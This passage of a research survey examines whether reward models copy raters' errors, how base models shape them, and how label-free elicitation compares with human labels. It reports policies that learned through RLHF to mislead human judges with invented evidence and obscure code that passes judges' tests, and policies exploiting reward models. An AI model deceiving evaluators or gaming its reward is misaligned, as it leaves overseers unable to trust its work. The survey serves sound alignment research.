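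Similar overall rates don't show copying either. People and reward models preferred the agreeable version about equally often, yet they disagreed on 40.6 per cent of the individual pairs. Since people were split roughly evenly, unrelated choices would have differed on about 50 per cent. For jargon, people and reward models disagreed on more than 50 per cent of pairs, while the rates in the table imply about 49 per cent by chance, so the reward models were not reproducing people's particular choices at all.

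The researchers reduced these biases by training the reward models further on 1,500 extra pairs in which the rejected answer was the long, vague or jargon-filled one. The models then preferred the longer version in 45.2 per cent of pairs, down from 60.1, and the version with more jargon in just over 23 per cent, down from 47.5. Their average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9 per cent. It took few examples to change how much weight the models gave to these features, which suggests that the models could already recognise them.

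A preference for length is not always a mistake, because some questions need a long answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier researchers who balanced their training data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but the reward model also became less accurate overall. On prompts where raters wanted the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled. The same paper cites evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, because if longer answers consistently score even slightly higher, training pushes the policy to lengthen every answer.

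### Factual errors and larger reward models

If reward models copy their raters, more capable models should be better at learning the raters' habits. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few tests of this that vary size within one model family. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more net votes counted as preferred, so the raters were the sites' users.

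Voters somewhat favoured longer answers and more formatting. The reward models' choices depended on these features more than the votes did, but the dependence tended to weaken as the models grew and trained on more data. Early in training, one model was right on 82 per cent of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent of those where they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the second group then rose steadily without falling on the first.

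Larger models therefore relied less on length, but their reliance fell only toward the voters' level, not below it. A model that was just getting better at predicting voters would show the same pattern, so this doesn't show that larger models corrected the voters' habit. It does count against the idea that larger models exaggerate simple habits more. Part of the remaining excess may come from comparing a model's consistent verdicts with noisy votes.

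*WorldPM* also tests how well models spot inserted factual errors, and every model size improved as it trained on more votes. On harder questions with checked answers, such as graduate-level science, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes got worse with more training, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout.

For another comparison, the researchers trained Qwen models of two sizes directly on existing preference datasets, without the Stack Exchange votes. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, and RLHFlow has about 800,000 comparisons. The table shows percentage accuracy on pairs of answers, where guessing would score 50.

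| Test | HelpSteer2, 7B | HelpSteer2, 72B | RLHFlow, 7B | RLHFlow, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted factual errors | 78.3 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Well-written but wrong or off-topic answers | 78.9 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 87.9 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| Chatbot Arena voters' choices | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |

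With the same labels, the larger model was usually better at spotting errors, and on RLHFlow it was better on all six tests. Its lead on most tests was bigger on the dataset with more labels, though it should have shrunk if strong models mainly became better at copying mistakes. But the two datasets differ in more than size, and these figures don't show how often the raters would have missed the same errors. The larger model may also have repeated some of the raters' mistakes while using its own knowledge to avoid many others.

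Size helped less when the task was to predict taste, and larger models did not always predict raters better. On tests that used people's or GPT-4's preferences as the correct answer, *WorldPM* found no steady improvement with more training or larger models. One reason was that Chatbot Arena voters gave more weight to length and formatting than the larger models did. After the researchers adjusted for this, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted those voters' choices better than the 7-billion-parameter one. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which tested reward models on creative writing with differences in objective quality removed, found that 27-billion-parameter models did worse than 7-billion-parameter ones.

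Random errors also affected a larger model less in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a share of the HH-RLHF dataset. Swapping about 16 per cent of the labels halved the average score gap between the two answers for a DeBERTa model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters required swapping about 33 per cent. The two models also differ in design, so size may not be the only cause.

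Reward models contradict many of their own training labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), the predictions of a reward model trained on all the human labels in a dataset still differed from 25 per cent of those labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR, a set of summaries. A policy trained on the data with those labels reversed improved more than one trained on the original data, which suggests that more of the reversals were right than wrong. The corrected errors were probably slips and individual quirks rather than habits that most raters share.

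### When a policy exploits what raters miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had reliable correct answers, which the judges could not see.

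For the passages, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This imitated their human judges, who usually tried only two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two humans.

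Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each passage answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
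| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more often correct, but people approved of them more. On passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. On programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs, so they had not become careless.

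As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Much of the damage therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

This is direct evidence about policies but only indirect evidence about what reward models know. The programming reward was a fixed rule, so there was no reward model to copy human errors. On passages, the reward models may have favoured false arguments because they copied human errors, lacked the relevant knowledge or had an unrelated quirk. One of these reward models was trained on judgments of arguments from people who had no time limit, so the errors of the judges under time pressure don't measure its raters' errors.

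### Can wrong answers leave a model worse than before?

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision can leave a model worse than its base model. They cite *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), which did find such a decline. In that study, however, other language models had extracted the training answers from educational websites and polished them, and around half were wrong. The study used no raters' labels and no reward model.

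The researchers trained three base models with 7 billion parameters to reproduce 50,000 of these answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on 50,000 answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Before training | Unchecked answers | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% |
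| Qwen2.5-Math | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% |

Training on wrong answers clearly harmed Qwen2.5, but something else about the training, perhaps the style of the solutions, must also have lowered its scores. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it fell from 85.4 to 59.5 per cent after training on unchecked answers, but also to 70.8 per cent after training on checked ones. When Wang, Yue and Chen instead trained it to write GPT-4o's criticisms of the unchecked answers, its average rose to 48.6 per cent, so wrong answers in the training data did no harm when the model was not learning to produce them.

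*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a similar decline in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on data in which even 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, the model produced noticeably more harmful outputs than the original did. These errors were not raters' mistakes either. Both studies trained models to write whole answers, and a wrong answer trains the model on every step of a faulty solution. A preference label contains much less information because it records only which of two existing answers was preferred. A reward model might therefore suffer less from the same error rate, or more if all the errors follow one simple pattern.

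### Did the labels cause the bias?

A reward model can share a bias with its raters without having learned it from them. Canavan and colleagues gave a Llama model that had only been pretrained two solutions to a word problem and asked which was correct. In some prompts, they added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods for reading off the model's judgment by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the punctuation of a solution usually lowered it by less than 5. The model was swayed by stated opinions before it had seen any preference labels, so a reward model could inherit this bias from its base model.

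Sycophancy can also appear in labels that no human wrote. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled pairs according to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Gemma's sycophancy may come from human feedback in its own training.

The clearest evidence on length comes from the runs in *Aligning to Illusions* with half the labels swapped. Those labels carry no information about which answer is better, yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A reward model that learns nothing useful from its labels may therefore rely on length instead. Sparse data could have a similar effect, which would fit the finding in *WorldPM* that models relied less on length as they trained on more votes.

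A study could separate these causes by training three reward models from the same base model: one on raters' labels, one on ground truth and one on shuffled labels. A bias that appears in all three probably comes from the base model or the training method, not from the raters. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of labels would show whether the bias is a temporary shortcut, and repeating it with different sizes of one model family would show whether stronger models copy more of the raters' errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns that reported trends with size may instead reflect differences in model family, preference data or test design.

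The test pairs matter as much as the training. The people who labelled the training data should judge the same pairs as the reward model, with several votes on each. For sycophancy, the survey recommends using questions with known answers, changing the user's stated opinion, controlling for the order of the answers, and measuring agreement separately from correctness. If only the user's opinion changes and the answers stay the same, any change in ranking must come from the opinion. Tests for length bias need some pairs in which the extra words add nothing and others in which they add something the user needs. Otherwise, a model that has learned to dislike long answers could pass as unbiased.

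## How much of a reward model's judgment comes from pretraining?

Researchers can measure a base model's influence by training different base models on the same preference data. The resulting reward models differ in which values and writing they score higher and in how often they are right, so the labels don't fully determine the scores. Some of these differences come from pretraining, and others from the instruction tuning that many base models receive afterwards.

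### "Love" and "Freedom"

Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers used exhaustive token search, a method from one of their earlier studies. They asked a question that needs only one word, had the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its fixed vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the results. Because the search covers every token, it always finds the one-token answer that the reward model scores highest.

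The earlier study compared how reward models scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across ten models, the choice of base model explained 27 per cent of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

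The 2026 paper tested whether these two words were part of a wider pattern. It used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "capability") and communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "love"). Half of the 54 questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so a tendency to score certain words higher regardless of the question can't explain it. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

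Both Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. Their top ten included five communion words and no agency words on average, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. But each group also ranked the same kinds of words higher when the question asked for the worst thing, so these differences may have little to do with approval.

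### Tracing the difference to pretraining

To find out where the preference for agency or communion began, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama language models gave to the same words. The split was already present in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model.

They also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. In the standard theory of RLHF, training a model $\pi_1$ on a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point, produces a model $\pi_2$ whose probabilities reveal the reward:

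$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The formula works for any two models, even if neither came from the other. But it gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities.

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40. The log ratio is 2.08 and the average probability is 0.225, so the weighted score, which is their product, is about 0.47. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but a weighted score of only about 0.000003.

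Christian and colleagues used real probabilities from the small instruction-tuned models to calculate weighted scores for more than 85,000 tokens for the step from Gemma to Llama. "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". They then compared all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" outscored "Love" in every pairing, and the gap grew as either model got larger, with one exception.

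This counts against the hope that larger models lose such leanings. But the weighted score also grows when a model puts more of its probability on a single answer, and larger models may just do that more. The comparison covers only language models, so it doesn't show how reward models of those sizes would differ after training.

### Can preference data remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. They used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

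On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The rankings then settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. The models had moved towards each other, the Gemma-based one by raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one by raising its scores for communion words such as "families".

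More data helped, whichever dataset it came from, but mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 preference pairs in these experiments. The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap did not narrow during training on Skywork. Qwen and Llama still differed after training on 106,000 pairs.

The gap was also striking in two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method keeps the base model's original output layer and adds a penalty to preserve its ability to write text. That penalty could easily preserve the base model's leanings too, so the result doesn't show that the gap would survive ordinary training on 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues' own runs may also have preserved more of the base model than usual, because they used low-rank adaptation, which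 trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The controlled runs were also limited to small models and one-word answers, although the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. Ordinary preference data probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the runs mostly show what happens where labels give little guidance. They don't show how long a base model's leaning would last if thousands of labels directly contradicted it.

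### Effects on accuracy

The base model also affects how well a reward model judges answers that researchers can check. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for RewardBench 2, where most tests ask a model to pick the one correct answer out of four. The table shows the best results for five base models, all trained on the same combination of two preference datasets. GPT-4o labeled the larger dataset.

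| Base model | Average score | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 |

After pretraining alone, Qwen led the smaller Llama by seven points in mathematics, and instruction tuning widened the lead to ten. Much of this lead therefore came from pretraining. However, instruction tuning raised Llama's average score by eight points and Qwen's by only five. A study that compares only instruction-tuned models can't separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning.

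Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models on HelpSteer2, the small human-labelled dataset, and tested them on the original RewardBench. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3 to 14 per cent. Chat models that did well on existing tests of knowledge and reasoning usually made better reward models. For many of those tests, the correlation between the test score and the reward model's score was 0.8 or more.

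In a separate comparison, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 72.9 after pretraining alone and 84.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then lowered the score to 80.2. Malik and colleagues saw no such decline when they tested the same three stages on RewardBench 2, so the effect of the later stages is unclear.

### A preference for familiar text

Reward models also slightly favor text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different bases rank them. Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and for Tulu, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama. Answer quality alone wouldn't explain this difference, because all the reward models ranked the same answers.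 The effect was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the models by training data. *One Bias After Another* also found a bias towards the styles of particular models in the five reward models it tested.

The match between a reward model and the policy it trains mattered more than this small lean might suggest. Malik and colleagues used several reward models to train a Tulu policy that scored 54.1 on a set of tasks before training. Decent reward models built on Tulu raised the policy's score to about 60. Three built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama had higher RewardBench 2 scores, but raised the policy's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The same three did best at picking the top answer from 16 finished ones.

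Tulu and Meta's instruction-tuned model were both trained from the same pretrained Llama, so this mismatch must come from later training. Malik and colleagues did not test whether the preference for familiar text causes the mismatch.

### Same labels, larger models

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, a larger model from the same family should judge better after training on the same labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on helpfulness data. Accuracy rose with both model size and the number of labels, but multiplying the labels by a given factor helped about twice as much as multiplying the parameters by the same factor. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the raters, so a model that copied the raters more closely would also score higher.

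Tests with checked answers are more informative. Ahrabian and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on HelpSteer2 in two ways. One version learned from comparisons between answers, and the other learned to predict raters' scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The table gives percentage accuracy on two parts of RewardBench, where guessing would score 50. "Hard chat" consists largely of pairs in which the worse answer is designed to mislead the judge, and "reasoning" covers mathematics and code.

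| Parameters | Hard chat, comparisons | Hard chat, scores | Reasoning, comparisons | Reasoning, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 42.5 | 45.6 | 69.5 | 48.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.6 | 56.4 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| 3 billion | 57.0 | 63.4 | 75.8 | 85.3 |
| 7 billion | 61.8 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 90.7 |

The smallest model did worse than chance on hard chat, so it usually preferred the misleading answers. The largest, trained on the same labels, usually chose correctly. Reasoning accuracy rose steadily with model size only under the second method. When the models learned from comparisons, it peaked at 1.5 billion parameters, and Ahrabian and colleagues report that this method was less stable and overfitted more.

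*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used far more data, training Qwen3 and Llama models on the same 26 million pairs curated by people and AI systems together. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3's factuality score rose from 77.4 to 79.9 and its mathematics score from 73.2 to 77.0 between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Llama's factuality score rose from 76.2 to 84.6 and its mathematics score from 69.4 to 77.6 between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. The two 8-billion-parameter models were almost equal in mathematics, whereas the older Qwen had led Llama by ten points in Malik and colleagues' runs. The extra data may have made up for what Llama lacked, although the Qwen models were also newer.

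A model may also need to be large before more labels help. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues' study of votes on Stack Exchange, only the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on all the tests with checked answers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them.

Another of their experiments provides some of the best evidence for the elicitation account. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 pairs from across Stack Exchange, and another on pairs from its mathematics board alone. The mathematics-only model scored 83.3 on RewardBench, which also covers chat and safety, against 84.4 for the other. Both predicted Chatbot Arena votes with about 63 per cent accuracy. Votes on mathematical answers can hardly have taught the model what makes a good reply on other subjects. More likely, training on them led it to use a general sense of answer quality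 that it already had.

### Inherited judgment and correct judgment

What a reward model retains from pretraining supports the optimistic account only if it is correct where raters are wrong. A preference for "Love" over "Freedom" is neither correct nor incorrect, and a reward model's preference for its base model's prose is not reliably connected to accuracy. Qwen's advantage in mathematics is different because it consists of getting more answers right.

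A leaning inherited from pretraining usually makes a reward model less accurate than its raters if it is unrelated to correctness. Suppose raters choose correctly in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and the reward model agrees with them except in 100 cases where such a leaning reverses the choice. If those cases are a random sample, the raters were right in about 80 of them, so the reward model loses about 80 correct choices and gains about 20. Its accuracy is then about 74 per cent, compared with the raters' 80. If the reversals instead come from knowledge and 75 of them are right, its accuracy is 85 per cent. The reward model is more accurate than its raters only if more than half of its reversals are right.

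None of the series that vary only in size includes this figure. In these series, larger models make fewer mistakes overall after training on the same labels, as the optimistic account predicts. But the larger models may have improved mainly on comparisons like those the raters had judged correctly. Careful annotation in HelpSteer2 and curation in Skywork's data also left fewer errors to copy, so these series are an easy test of whether knowledge from pretraining can override bad labels.

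Comparing reward models with different pretrained base models can reveal some mistakes without ground truth. When two of them disagree about a pair that has one correct answer, exactly one is wrong. If they disagree on 10 per cent of such pairs, their average error rate is at least 5 per cent. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they were trained on the same raters' labels and may share much of their pretraining text.

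## Can a reward model judge better than its raters?

If pretraining gives a model a good sense of which answers are right, the model should be able to label its own training data, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. This tests the optimistic account directly, because a reward model trained without raters' labels cannot learn the mistakes in them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) develops such a method and compares it with training on human labels.

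### Labels that predict one another

The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts from a pretrained model and unlabelled examples, such as claims that may be true or false. It searches for labels that fit together well according to the model's own probabilities, then fine-tunes the model on them.

The main measure of fit is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the algorithm hides the label of one example, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

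$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labelled dataset, $x_i$ an example, $y_i$ its label and $\theta$ the model. The sum is high when all the labels follow one concept that the model already represents, because the model can then infer each label from the rest. But it is also high when every example has the same label. The algorithm therefore counts contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem that both carry the label "true", and subtracts them:

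$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues start with a value of 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements. Statement 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and statement 2 is the reverse. Statement 3 is that hacking unit tests (getting a program past its tests by cheating) is more harmless than writing correct code, and statement 4 is the reverse. The labels must differ within each pair, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. A model with some idea of what "harmless" means can predict the label of statement 4 from the label of statement 2, so the labelling in which only 2 and 4 are true gets a high score. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

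| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $\alpha\,\mathcal{P}$ | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

With these numbers, calling every statement true gets the best score, because four contradictions subtract only four points. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) In practice, too, Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

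The search begins with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels, and checks for contradictions. If two examples have contradictory labels, it tries every consistent way of labelling them and keeps the one with the highest score. The algorithm accepts the whole change if it raises the score. It may also accept a change that lowers the score, with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger and as the search goes on. With the paper's settings, a drop of five points has about a 60 per cent chance of acceptance at the start and about 2 per cent after a thousand steps. This technique, called simulated annealing, helps a search escape a poor early solution.

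When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately, because later steps can correct early labels.

### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama models that had only been pretrained. The table gives percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on each set of labels.

| Task | Source of the test answers | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
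|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to word problems (GSM8K) | Answer key and a check of each step | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Answer key | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Authors' own descriptions of themselves | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| More helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | Majority vote of four people | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

On the first three tasks, ICM came within about one point of training on correct labels. The result on misconceptions is particularly relevant to the copying account, because labels based on what people tend to believe could also predict one another. On this dataset, the search still settled on mostly true labels.

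With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did moderately worse on the misconceptions than correct labels did, but with the 70-billion-parameter version it did about as well. We would expect this if ICM can only bring out knowledge that the base model has.

Wen and colleagues at first doubted these results because they were so good. They reran the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and a co-author reproduced the findings on a Claude base model with separate code. They could not check whether Llama had seen the public datasets during pretraining. But when they asked the base models for answers directly, accuracy was about 60 per cent on the misconceptions and near 50 per cent on the word problems and Alpaca, which makes plain memorization less likely.

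Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models were just good at ignoring wrong labels. They flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels, then put each set into the prompt as examples. ICM's labels worked much better. This reverses the result from Burns and colleagues, whose students easily filtered out random flips but copied a weaker supervisor's errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. A wrong label from ICM is probably one the model would have got wrong anyway, so it conflicts little with that understanding. For the same reason, ICM cannot correct the mistake.

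### Better by what standard?

The blog task is the clearest case of a model outperforming people, because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the text. Five annotators read 100 test pairs and were right about 60 per cent of the time, against roughly 80 per cent for the model. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points either way, but that would not close the gap. The annotators were right only 53.8 per cent of the time on the 48 pairs they labelled as training examples, and giving the model those labels brought out much less of its ability. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study a skill that models have and people lack, and weren't interested in improving that skill for its own sake.

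On Alpaca, "better" means only that ICM predicted the majority view of four people more accurately than a model trained on one person's label per pair. The 2.5-point difference amounts to about 23 of the 933 test pairs. The comparison does not show that ICM beat the raters themselves, since 65.5 per cent is the score of a model trained on their labels.

A majority vote reduces random mistakes but reinforces errors that most raters share. If four people each independently have a 70 per cent chance of picking the better answer, the majority picks it about 89 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. If a fluent but false answer instead has a 70 per cent chance of fooling each person, the majority prefers the false answer equally often. A model could therefore outperform individual raters on this test by averaging out their careless mistakes, while still sharing every error that most people make.

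The word problems and the questions about misconceptions have independent answers, but Wen and colleagues did not compare ICM with human raters on them. The results show that the base model had the knowledge, but not whether people would have labelled the same questions better or worse.

GPT-4o's labels produced almost the same accuracy on Alpaca as human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train commercial chat models may limit how well those models judge helpfulness. If so, post-training made GPT-4o's judgments more like its raters' and less accurate than they could have been. One pair of similar accuracies is weak evidence for this, though it is what we would expect if models copy their raters' errors.

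### A reward model for Claude

The largest test replaced the human labels for a commercial assistant. Thousands of real conversations don't fit in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM that uses fine-tuning instead. It splits the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all parts but one, and has that copy relabel the part left out. Where labels conflict, it keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to match. It then merges the parts and repeats.

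With this method, the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. They then trained an assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, where it also learned faster, and worse on mathematics and code.

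These scores came from a third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus for production use, so a higher score means the assistant's answers were closer to what that model rewards. Its training labels may have had the same flaws as the experiment's labels, which would favour the human-supervised assistant. It may also share biases with the label-free reward model, since both come from the Claude 4 family and reward models keep some of their base model's preferences. Either bias could affect the comparison, and the scores alone can't show which was larger.

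Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, where human labels did better than expected from the assistants' scores. With 5,000 pairs each, ICM scored slightly higher than human labels when the base model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, but lower on average when it was the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, hard chat and a set of mathematics problems, most of the reward models were close to chance. The Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 per cent.

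This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the optimistic account, in which stronger models need their raters less. ICM improved with a stronger base model, from 69 to 79 per cent on average, but training on human labels improved even more. Good labels apparently added something to Sonnet's own sense of a helpful answer. ICM did better when labels were scarce. Trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2 per cent with Haiku and 6 per cent with Sonnet.

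### Grading mathematics step by step

The label-free Claude assistant was weak at mathematics, but a later method did well at it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that grades each step of a solution. Such models normally need an expert to mark the first mistake.

Gadetsky and colleagues' method inserts a plus sign after each step before a supposed mistake and a minus sign after the mistake itself, then measures the probability a language model assigns to those signs. It scores several solutions together, so the signs on earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The reward model learns to place the first mistake where this joint score is highest. As with ICM, giving every solution the same label could raise the score without any real judgment, so they had to add a correction.

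The label-free reward model and a supervised one both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the supervised one was trained on the dataset's step-by-step labels. When each chose the best of eight solutions from the policy, average accuracy over three tests was 60.1 per cent with the label-free model and 60.0 per cent with the supervised one. A judge that always picked a correct solution when there was one would have reached 69.1 per cent, so both models missed many correct solutions.

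The two reward models differed more when used to train a policy. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model as the policy, training against the supervised reward model collapsed within 50 steps as the policy learned to exploit it. Training against the label-free model ran to the end without signs of exploitation. A general-purpose Qwen policy eventually exploited both. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the label-free model is more robust. Fitting labels may give a reward model extra quirks that a policy can exploit, but the experiment doesn't test this. The label-free model is also still worse than the best supervised ones at locating mistakes.

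### When a model confidently contradicts a label

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models are right when they dispute a human label, though these models had not been trained on the labels. They asked four models whether one text was factually consistent with another, averaged the answers over several prompts, and compared the result with the existing labels on 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two experts then judged the disputed cases without seeing the original label or the models' answer. The last column shows the share of disputed labels that the experts found to be wrong.

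| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Disputes in which the models were right |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 46% |
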